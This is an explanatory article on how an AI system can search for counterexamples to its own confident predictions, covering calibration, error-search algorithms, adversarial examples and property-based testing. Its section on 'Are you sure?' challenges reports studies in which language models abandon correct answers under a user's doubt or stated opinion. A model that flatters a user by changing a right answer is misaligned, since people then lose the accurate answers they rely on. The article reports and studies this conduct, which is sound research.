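# How an AI system can search for counterexamples to its own confident predictions

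## What it means for a system to test its own confident predictions

In a self-test, an AI system picks predictions it has made with high confidence, builds cases on which they might fail, and checks whether they do. A prediction here is any output that can be right or wrong, such as an image label, an answer to a question, or a program offered as a solution. Most interest in self-tests has been in language models, which learn to continue text, because people and other software now act on their answers, and a confident wrong answer looks just like a confident right one.

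Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The model writes one that returns true when the year is divisible by 4, and reports 97% confidence that it is correct. The function gives the right result for 1996, 2023 and 2024. But it also returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year, because in the Gregorian calendar a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. Over a full 400-year cycle it fails on three years, such as 2100, 2200 and 2300.

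### Reading a model's confidence

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being right. An image classifier outputs this number along with the class it predicts. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with no single number for the whole answer, so researchers have to construct one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods for constructing it into three families.

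Token-level methods calculate confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, often taking their geometric mean so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Consistency methods ask the model the same question many times and measure the share of samples that agree on the most common answer. They work even where a commercial interface hides the token probabilities, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives another reason to use them, which is that raw token probabilities do not always capture whether the meaning of an answer is reliable. A third method is to ask the model how sure it is, which produces a stated confidence like the 97% in the leap-year example.

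Two readings of a model's confidence can differ a great deal, even when they are of the same kind. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its token probabilities. Mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

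Some measures of a model's confidence also separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trivia questions and compared randomly chosen right answers with randomly chosen wrong ones. The right answer had the higher stated confidence only about 56% of the time, while chance would give 50%. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, the figure was about 85%. A larger model may do better, but "97% confident" means little without knowing how the number was obtained.

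### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of answers given at 90% confidence, 90% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the predicted answer, Y the right one and P̂ the confidence. Confidence varies continuously, so no finite set of answers can verify this exactly. The usual approximation sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

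$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model's n answers are divided into M bins. B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into three bins as follows.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
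|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.010 + 0.000 + 0.075 = 0.085. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model got ten answers wrong instead of the two or three expected from a calibrated model.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. This model was right 64 times in 100, so if it had attached a confidence of 0.64 to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, with nothing to distinguish the 36 errors from the correct answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe this weakness and note that ECE also depends on the choice of bins. They found no calibration figures in the public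 reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they present this check as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The omission matters because the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to damage calibration even as accuracy improves.

Calibration is also a property of a whole set of answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 97% confidence, about three are wrong, and the confidence doesn't show which. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls such high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". Its example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separated the two perfectly in training, so the classifier labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Better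 calibration would lower the average confidence in such labels, but finding the white dog would still require a search.

### Claims and counterexamples

A search needs a definition of what would count as success. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, supply one. A claim has conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true when every input x that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

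$$H(x) \Rightarrow P(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. In the leap-year case, H(x) is "x is a year in the Gregorian calendar" and P(x) is "the function returns true exactly when x is a leap year". The year 1900 is a counterexample because it satisfies H but not P.

A failure is a counterexample only if the input satisfies H. A string of letters may crash the function, but it is not a year, so the crash does not refute the prediction. If the person who asked for the function needed it only for dates from 1901 to 2099, then 1900 does not satisfy H and the function is correct. Reporting 1900 would then be a false alarm, meaning a reported counterexample to a correct prediction. Many disputes about whether a program has a bug are disagreements about what H should be.

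The model's 97% confidence was in the claim that the function is correct. The function gives the right result for 397 of every 400 years, or 99.25% of them, but even one wrong result makes that claim false.

A single answer, such as the label "cat" on one photograph, covers only one case, so there are no other cases to search for a counterexample. A tester can check the answer directly, or look for a general rule behind it and search for counterexamples to that rule. If the classifier in effect treats all light-coloured animals as cats, any white dog is a counterexample.

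A tester looks for failures rather than collecting successes because a single case can contradict a universal statement, but a universal statement never follows from statements about single cases. The philosopher of science Karl Popper put this asymmetry at the centre of his account of scientific method. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", however many white swans have been seen. Someone who checked the leap-year function on every year from 1901 to 2099 would collect 199 successes without proving it correct, while checking 1900 alone would show that it is wrong. A refutation also depends on an accurate observation, which a misread almanac would not provide. Successes do amount to a proof if they exhaust H. The leap-year pattern and the function's output both repeat every 400 years, so checking 400 consecutive years would settle whether the function is correct, but only for a tester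 who already knew about the repetition. For most claims about the world, no such shortcut exists, and statistics is needed to work out how far a run of successes should raise confidence.

### The five steps

1. **Select a prediction.** A system makes far more predictions than it can test, so it needs some rule for choosing among those it holds with high confidence. Here it picks the leap-year function.

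2. **Build a challenge.** A challenge is an input built to make a particular claim fail. Checking 1996, 2023 and 2024 did little, since almost any plausible wrong function would pass on them too. Century years are a better choice, because they are where calendar rules have exceptions.

3. **Answer the challenge in a fresh context.** For a program this just means running it on the new input, and the function returns true for 1900. When the prediction is an answer in words, the system puts the challenge to the model in a new session where the model does not see its earlier answer.

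4. **Consult an oracle.** The oracle is whatever decides the right answer to the challenge, in this case a trusted calendar program, which gives false for 1900. Sinha and colleagues, working with faulty programs from coding competitions, split this step in two: a script first confirms that the input meets the problem's constraints, and then the faulty program's output goes up against that of a correct one.

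5. **Revise the answer or the confidence.** The system repairs the function, or, if it cannot, stops claiming 97%. Had the function passed, its confidence might have risen a little.

The fresh context in step 3 guards against a known bias. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral-judgement questions. They found that a model repeats an answer already in the conversation more often than it would give that answer in independent samples, even when nobody pushes back. A new session removes this bias but adds no information. Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked the same question a second time, then asked again in a new chat. The model got none of them right. When Tran supplied the correct answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. The zero is less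 surprising than it looks, because Tran had the model pick its most likely token at each point, and a model run that way should give much the same answer whenever it gets the same question. That is a good reason for a self-test to ask a different question in the new session and to use an oracle.

Step 5 can also go wrong. A hasty repair of the leap-year function might exclude every year divisible by 100. That fixes 1900 but makes the function wrong about 2000. The new version fails on one year in 400 instead of three, but that year falls within the span where the original never failed. The repaired function is a new prediction, so it needs its own test.

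### Procedures that resemble a self-test

The simplest way to question a model's answer is to ask "Are you sure?". The question offers no new case and no independent check, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to the doubt alone. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested this on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67, changing 72 right answers to wrong ones and correcting 6 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132, but fell to 49 when told "You are wrong!" instead. Newer models have since replaced these, and 200 questions is a small set, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance. Models also change their answers when the challenge includes a counterargument. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven frontier models did so at rates from 17.5% to 97.3%.

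Doubt sometimes leads a model to check its answer. On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed written calculation in 15% of its replies when nobody objected and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections they tried. When it recalculated, it usually ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, told that the user held the opposite view, mostly switched without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. The rate of changed answers alone would not distinguish these two behaviors. Recalculating helped Sonnet, and a self-test prompts that step directly.

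Majority voting, which samples many answers to one question and returns the most common, has a different weakness. It assumes that an uncertain model will scatter its errors, but a model can also produce the same wrong answer on every sample, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out. If a model has the calendar rule wrong, twenty samples may well yield twenty functions that test only for divisibility by 4, and the vote is unanimous. A self-test can expose the error because it changes the input, for example to the year 1900, while voting only resamples answers to the same question. Repeated errors like this are not rare on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA set, and 28% of the distinct cases were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, although a minority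 of the questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. A system can still combine voting with another check, but it must then watch for what *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls regressions, cases where the check replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one.

Self-testing most closely resembles testing by outsiders, who also look for inputs on which a confident prediction fails. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their method for people who have no access to a model's workings or training data, as with the risk scores some courts use in sentencing. The tester sees a label and a confidence for each input and must query an oracle for every true label. A system that tests itself can, at least in principle, choose better tests because it can start from the assumption behind its answer. It can also run the test before anyone relies on the answer. But it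 chooses tests with the same knowledge that produced the prediction, so a model that never learned that most century years aren't leap years has no particular reason to test its leap-year rule on 1900.

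## Which confident predictions to attack

Every check in a self-test takes some of an oracle's time, so a system should use its checks on confident predictions that are likely to be wrong.

Active learning is the usual way to choose which examples to label when labels are limited. In its most common form, uncertainty sampling, a person labels the examples on which the model is least confident, because those teach the model most about the boundary between classes. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photograph that may or may not show a cat, which a person checks only if the model is unsure. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photographs, 2,000 of them at less than 90% confidence, and there is money for 500 human labels. Uncertainty sampling uses all 500 on photographs below 90%, so it can't find any errors among the other 8,000.

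Random sampling does reach the confident predictions, but slowly. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, then 20,000 random pages include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also see about 1,000 wrongly flagged pages.

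### Paying people for confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for errors by two web page classifiers. One flagged hate speech and the other adult content, so that advertisers could avoid such pages. A worker entered a web address, saw how the classifier labeled the page, and submitted it if the label looked wrong. Trusted judges then checked the page. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for a confirmed error. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong label, so workers earned the most for offensive pages that it had labeled inoffensive with near certainty.

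Getting the incentives right took several attempts. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since these are much easier to find. The researchers then set up a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had let through.

In the final version, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a random sample with equal numbers from each band of confidence. For adult content the figures were over 25% and 16%. The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success, because they saw the classifier's verdict before submitting and could drop a page it got right, and the 27% doesn't count dropped pages. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors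 in the random sample were near misses.

The errors the workers found also followed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on them, and it learned to tell the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones, which would have been hard if the errors had been isolated oddities. The model did poorly on the errors from the random sample. So the workers had found whole regions where the classifier failed, and an algorithm can exploit such regions.

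### Exploring groups of similar predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues built such an algorithm. It starts from all the predictions of one class, such as "cat", that the model made with more than 65% confidence, and proceeds in two stages.

The first stage divides these predictions into groups, each defined by a short description of its features, such as "white fur and no whiskers". The algorithm gives a description a lower penalty if the predictions it covers are similar in features and confidence, if they lie far from other groups, and if the description is short. It repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining predictions relative to its penalty, until every prediction belongs to a group.

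The second stage decides which group to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. The algorithm draws one prediction from every group and asks the oracle for its label. After that it always picks the group i with the highest value of

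$$\bar{u}(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}}$$

where ū(i) is the average reward from the group so far, N_i the number of draws from it, and N the number of draws from all groups. An error earns 1, and the algorithm subtracts a charge for the labelling. Leaving that charge aside, suppose one group has given 3 errors in 5 draws and another 1 error in 2. The first scores 0.60 + 0.88 = 1.48 and the second 0.50 + 1.39 = 1.89, so the algorithm draws from the second, about which it knows less. The full method also gives old draws less weight as a group empties, since each draw removes a prediction and changes the share of errors among the rest.

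On a classifier trained without white or brown dogs, the algorithm often sampled from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It seldom sampled from a group of white cats, which the classifier mostly labeled correctly. The algorithm did better than random sampling, uncertainty sampling, and two methods that picked the images least like the training data. It did so without access to the training data, which those two methods had.

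The method works only if errors cluster together and the recorded features can separate them from correct predictions. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives a made-up example in which the features can't. A model predicts who will pass a mathematics course. Most students in its training data already knew the material, so it learned to associate little time on the lecture videos with passing. The model then confidently predicts a pass for a student who watches little because he is struggling, and he gets no help from the teacher. The data contain nothing about prior knowledge, so no grouping by the recorded features can isolate such students.

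Even when errors cluster, a bandit can find too many of the same kind. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that most of the first five errors an ideal bandit would return on cat and dog images were tabby cats near a cage. The bandit's reward is the same for a sixth such image as for the first error of a new kind. Their method gives a newly found error credit for each prediction it resembles, weighted by the model's confidence in that prediction, but little credit where an earlier error already covers the same area.

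Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, again use people in the search. They approximate the model's confident predictions with simple rules and ask workers for cases that break a given rule, using a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show them. Of these methods, theirs is the closest to searching for counterexamples to a general rule.

### Counting errors against the stated confidence

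The algorithmic searches count any error above 65% confidence as a find, but a calibrated model is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes at 65% confidence. A search can therefore collect many errors just above the threshold that show only that the model's confidence was accurate. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, showed that this happens in practice. On all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets, taking the least confident predictions above the threshold scored higher on their measure than the search they had designed for it.

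Maurer and Bennette proposed a different score, adapted from a statistic that hospitals use to compare deaths among their patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risk. The standardized discovery ratio (SDR) is the number of errors found divided by the number that the stated confidences imply:

$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found in } Q}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - \hat{p}_q)}$$

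Q is the set of predictions the tester checked, and p̂_q is the model's confidence in prediction q. If the tester checks forty predictions at 95% confidence, the expected number of errors is 40 × 0.05 = 2, so finding 6 gives a ratio of 3. The ratio is unstable when the expected number of errors is small. One error among ten predictions at 99.9% gives a ratio of 100, and for the pages that the hate-speech classifier passed at 100% confidence, the ratio is undefined because the expected number of errors is zero.

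To find errors that raise this ratio, Maurer and Bennette borrowed from the problem of where to build warehouses, in which each new site should be valuable in itself and also close to customers that no existing site serves. Their search tries to maximise

$$W = \sum_{q \in S} \ln\frac{1}{1 - \hat{p}_q} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{q \in S} d(x, q)$$

where S is the set of errors found so far, n the number of predictions, and d(x, q) the distance between two inputs. The first term rewards an error more the more confident the model was: about 1.2 at 70% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. The second term is the average distance from a prediction to the nearest known error, and it penalises finds that all lie close together.

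The search needs an estimate of how likely each prediction is to be wrong. At first it uses 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the model's stated confidence. Once the oracle has returned at least one error and one correct prediction, the search fits a logistic regression that estimates the chance of error from the input's features and the confidence, and updates it after every label. While the search still uses 1 − p̂, the expected reward is (1 − p̂) ln(1/(1 − p̂)), which is largest at a confidence of about 63%, so apart from the distance term the search initially favors the least confident predictions available. It moves to more confident ones only after the labels suggest that the model is wrong there more often than its stated confidence implies.

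Maurer and Bennette ran each search 1,000 times, with 100 labels for every 1,000 predictions. On the cat and dog images, their method's median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's method and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On two collections of sentences from film reviews and summaries, all the methods did about equally well, because the classifiers were most overconfident in predictions just above the threshold, which even the simplest search covers.

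### Ranking by how small a change flips the answer

The searches so far learn where errors lie from the oracle's labels. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, use a signal that is available before anyone has labelled anything. For each image, an algorithm looks for the smallest change in the pixels that makes the classifier change its answer. The search then compares the size of that change with what is typical at the same confidence:

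$$\mathrm{AdvDist}(x) = \mathrm{MAE}(x, x') - F(\hat{p}_x)$$

Here x′ is the altered image, MAE is the average difference per pixel between it and the original, and F is a smooth curve, fitted through all the images, that gives the usual size of change at each confidence level. The classifier's prediction flips much more easily for an image with a strongly negative value than for other images it is equally sure about. The oracle labels the images with strongly negative values first.

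The reasoning is that if a small change to an image flips the classifier's answer, the image often already contains evidence for a different answer. In one case a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand in the picture. After a small change it answered "dog", and the dark nose then seemed to matter most. The nose was also in the original image, so the classifier should have been less sure of its first answer.

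Bennette and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers, each with a planted source of error. They left black cats out of the training set for a cat and dog classifier, tested a face classifier trained in colour on black-and-white pictures, and trained a shoe classifier for three times as long as it needed. They then corrected each classifier's calibration on held-out data with a single adjustment to all its output scores. Each search could label 50 of 2,000 images. On the cats and dogs, ranking by adversarial distance reached a ratio of about 4 after 20 labels and was still above 2 after 50, while the other searches, including the bandit and Bansal and Weld's, stayed near 1. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background. On the faces, the other methods also reached nearly 2, because the switch to black and white had made the classifier overconfident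 almost everywhere.

The falling ratio suggests using adversarial distance for the first labels, then switching to a search that learns from them. Adversarial distance also requires a measure of how large a change is. Pixel values provide one for images, but text has no equally obvious measure.

### What a ratio above one implies

Bennette and colleagues prove that, for a large enough random sample, an expected ratio above one means that the model is overconfident at some confidence level. The proof goes by contradiction. Let a(p) be the model's accuracy on predictions at confidence p, and suppose that a(p) is never below p. A randomly drawn prediction at confidence p̂_q is wrong with probability 1 − a(p̂_q), so for any set of confidences drawn

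$$E[\mathrm{SDR}] = \frac{\sum_q \bigl(1 - a(\hat{p}_q)\bigr)}{\sum_q (1 - \hat{p}_q)} \le 1$$

An expected ratio above one therefore contradicts the supposition. The published version divides the expected number of errors by the expected value of the denominator, but that quotient does not generally equal the expected value of the ratio. Holding the drawn confidences fixed, as here, corrects this by making the denominator constant, and the result then holds for samples of any size in which the ratio is defined.

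A model might make 1,000 predictions, all at 95% confidence, and get 50 wrong. Half of those errors could fall in a subgroup of 50 predictions, such as the photographs of white dogs.

| | Predictions | Errors implied | Actual errors | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 50 | 2.5 | 25 | 50% | 10 |
| All others | 950 | 47.5 | 25 | 97.4% | 0.53 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 1 |

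The model is perfectly calibrated at the only confidence level it uses, yet a search that goes straight to the subgroup gets a ratio of 10. The theorem still holds for predictions drawn at random, since 50 of them would contain 2.5 errors on average, for an expected ratio of one. It doesn't apply to the search, because the proof assumes that a prediction at 95% confidence is wrong with probability 5%, and inside the subgroup that probability is 50%.

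The proof requires random sampling within each confidence level. A tester may decide in advance to draw more predictions at 99% than at 70%, but can't choose among them by a feature such as white fur. All the selection methods above choose by features of that kind, and would be useless if they didn't. Bennette and colleagues say that a search almost certainly breaks the assumption, but they still take a ratio above one as a sign of overconfidence. That is right if it means overconfidence about the kind of case the search picked out. Their cat and dog classifier may well be an example, since it showed very little overconfidence overall and the search still reached a ratio of 4.

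A stricter standard, calibration within groups, rules out the case in the table. It requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p,\; X \in G) = p$$

for every confidence p and every group G in some chosen collection. (When the groups may overlap, computer scientists call this multicalibration.) A model that met it here would report 50% on the subgroup and 97.4% elsewhere. It might make exactly the same errors, but half of them would no longer be high-confidence errors, and a search aimed at any group in the collection would have an expected ratio of one. The single correction that Bennette and colleagues applied can't achieve this, because it treats a white dog and a white cat alike if the model gave them the same score.

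The collection must contain only groups that a tester can identify before seeing the oracle's answers. Otherwise "the 50 predictions that turned out wrong" would count as a group, with a ratio of 20, and every model that ever makes a confident error would fail. Chance can also produce a high ratio. A random set of 40 predictions at 95% from a calibrated model has six or more errors, a ratio of at least 3, about 1.4% of the time. A tester who looks at 20 such sets has roughly a one in four chance of finding a ratio of 3 or more. A suspicious group therefore needs a second sample before the tester concludes that the model is overconfident about it.

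### How often language models are confidently wrong

The experiments above used classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Language models also make confident errors, even on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first put each question to a model six times in a plain format, and counted the question as known if all six answers were correct. The models met this standard on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in the harder Natural Questions.

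They then asked the known questions again with different text in front, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models now answered between 3% and 14% of them wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the added text. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to known questions counted as certain.

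That range is a share of errors, not of all answers. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, about 9% of known questions produced an error under realistic prompts, and about 40% of those errors were certain by token probability. Together, these figures imply a certain error on roughly one known question in 27. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives fewer than one in 100. The threshold for "certain" can also be low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment of the same design, used a probability threshold of 0.5 for Mistral. The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions was worse, with about a fifth of its errors at 0.9 or higher.

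These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The study's 27-billion-parameter model was no less confident in its errors than its 9-billion-parameter model, but that is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026. Calibration results for those models are scarce, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the nine reports they checked.

A self-test has the best chance of catching errors on questions the model knows the answer to, because the model can produce the right answer when the wording changes. A system could therefore ask again in a fresh context with different wording, and send the answer to an oracle if it changes. This works least well on high-certainty errors, which matter most, because they tend to recur across prompts. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, the high-certainty errors overlapped by 13% to 41%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped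 by only 4% to 14%.

A model's internal activations may be a better guide. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to detect wrong answers. It detected errors the model made with high certainty nearly as well as errors in general. Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain did much worse on the high-certainty errors. A system with access to its own activations could use such a probe to rank its confident answers for testing, but someone would first have to train the probe on labelled examples.

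### Curiosity and random noise

An older way to make a machine look for its own mistakes is artificial curiosity, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed around 1990. An agent learns to predict what it will observe next and earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it gathers data where it predicts badly and gets better at predicting. But pure noise never becomes predictable, so the agent can end up watching static on a television. Schmidhuber soon suggested rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, so that the reward stops when there is nothing to learn.

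An agent that attacks only its confident predictions has less trouble with noise than one rewarded for any error. Suppose an agent predicts the flips of a fair coin. It is wrong half the time, so a reward for any error would keep it flipping forever. But if it states 50% confidence, it has made no confident prediction to attack. If it states 95%, it is wrong ten times as often as it claims, and it can correct this mistake by lowering its confidence to 50%.

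But rewarding every high-confidence error would bring the problem back. An agent that predicts heads on a coin weighted to land heads 95% of the time will be confidently wrong about once in 20 flips, however much it learns. Its reward should instead be the number of errors it makes minus the number its confidence implied. For the weighted coin, that difference averages zero, so the agent gains nothing by continuing to predict it.

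## Adversarial and out-of-distribution challenges

Once a system has picked a prediction to test, it needs inputs on which that prediction might fail. An adversarial challenge is an input the tester searched for because it seemed likely to make the prediction fail. An out-of-distribution challenge comes from a region, combination or condition that the training data lacked. A challenge can be either, both or neither, because the first term describes how the tester found the input and the second describes how the input relates to the training data.

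Suppose the model in the leap-year example learned its rule only from dates between 1901 and 2099.

| How the tester chose the year | Inside 1901–2099 | Outside 1901–2099 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2023: neither | 1850: out-of-distribution |
| By looking for exceptions to the rule | 2000: adversarial | 1900: both |

The function fails only on 1900. The year 2000 is still an adversarial challenge because the tester had good reason to expect the function to fail there, even though checking divisibility by 4 happens to give the right answer. If a tester had picked 1900 at random, it would be an out-of-distribution challenge but not an adversarial one.

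Training data can lack a region of inputs, such as the years before 1901. It can also lack a combination, such as a dog with light fur when a classifier has seen only dark dogs and light cats, or a condition, such as black and white when a face classifier was trained on colour images. Researchers know what is missing in these cases because they built the training sets. A large language model's training data is vast and rarely public, so a tester can seldom confirm that a question is out of distribution for it.

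### Following the gradient

Research on image classifiers uses "adversarial" more narrowly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use it for an ordinary input with a small change, chosen to do the most damage, that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Their fast gradient sign method finds such a change in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

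Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the loss that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The method then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts them to lower the loss on fixed images.

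Such small changes matter because their effects can add up. For example, if a model adds up 1,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.1, changing one pixel by ε = 0.01 shifts the total by only 0.001. But when every pixel is changed in the direction that pushes the total the same way, the shifts add up to 1. If each pixel moved up or down at random by the same amount, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the total would typically change by about 0.03.

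Random noise is a weak challenge to a prediction, and training on it gives little protection against adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits, using the gradient-sign method to change each pixel by ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks trained on noisy images still got 86% to 90% wrong. Training on gradient-sign images cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the remaining errors had an average confidence of 81.4%.

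Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to networks behaving almost linearly, like the model that adds up pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This is evidence against that explanation, but the method still works.

The altered image doesn't need a new label, because the method copies the label from the original. This assumes that a small change leaves the right answer the same, which is true when a digit is made slightly greyer but not when 1 is added to a year such as 1999.

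### When the right label is missing

The formula also needs the right label y for the original image. A system testing its own prediction doesn't have that label, but it can use its top answer instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommends the same substitution for a different reason. Models trained on gradient-sign images made with the true label learned to recognise the change itself, and then scored higher on altered images than on clean ones. The effect disappeared when the images were made without the true label.

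Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, use the model's whole set of output probabilities instead of its top answer. They look for the small change r that moves those probabilities the most:

$$r^{*} = \underset{\lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; D\bigl[\,p(y \mid x),\; p(y \mid x + r)\,\bigr]$$

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative and is zero when the change r is zero, so its gradient at that point is zero and gives the gradient-sign step no direction. If the label were instead the model's top answer, such as "cat" at 97%, there would still be a slope, because the 97% can fall. The method therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient's direction for the full change of size ε. Repeating the procedure brings the direction closer to the one in which D curves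 most steeply, though one round was enough in practice.

A search that uses the model's own answer instead of the true label can find different counterexamples. Suppose a classifier labels a white dog "cat". A gradient step computed with the true label pushes the image further from "dog", so the answer stays "cat". A step computed with the classifier's own label pushes the image away from "cat", and the answer may flip to "dog", the correct answer. Bennette and colleagues, who ranked images by how small a change flips the answer, count an altered image as adversarial even when the flip corrects the classifier's mistake. If the animal is still recognisable after the change, a flip shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but an oracle still has to decide which.

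### Random and property-based tests

Most programs have no useful gradient, so testers often draw inputs at random instead. The leap-year function fails on 3 years in every 400, so 100 years drawn uniformly at random from 1601 to 4000 have about a 53% chance of including a failure. If the test draws only century years, three draws give a 98% chance.

Property-based testing makes the choice of inputs an explicit part of the test. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as checking a claim, in the earlier sense, on sampled inputs. The claim is that if the program's input meets conditions H, then property P must hold. A generator draws inputs that meet H, and an oracle checks P on each input and the program's output. Libraries such as QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python run the test and shrink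 a failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

A weak oracle can miss failures that a good generator triggers. Suppose a sorting function drops repeated numbers. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass on every list. A test that also checks whether the output contains the same elements as the input will fail on lists with repeats, and shrinking can reduce the failing input to a list of two equal numbers. An oracle doesn't need the correct output. For example, it can test a sine function by checking that sin(π − x) equals sin(x). In Naziri and colleagues' study, 41% of the oracles compared the output with that of another run or another implementation.

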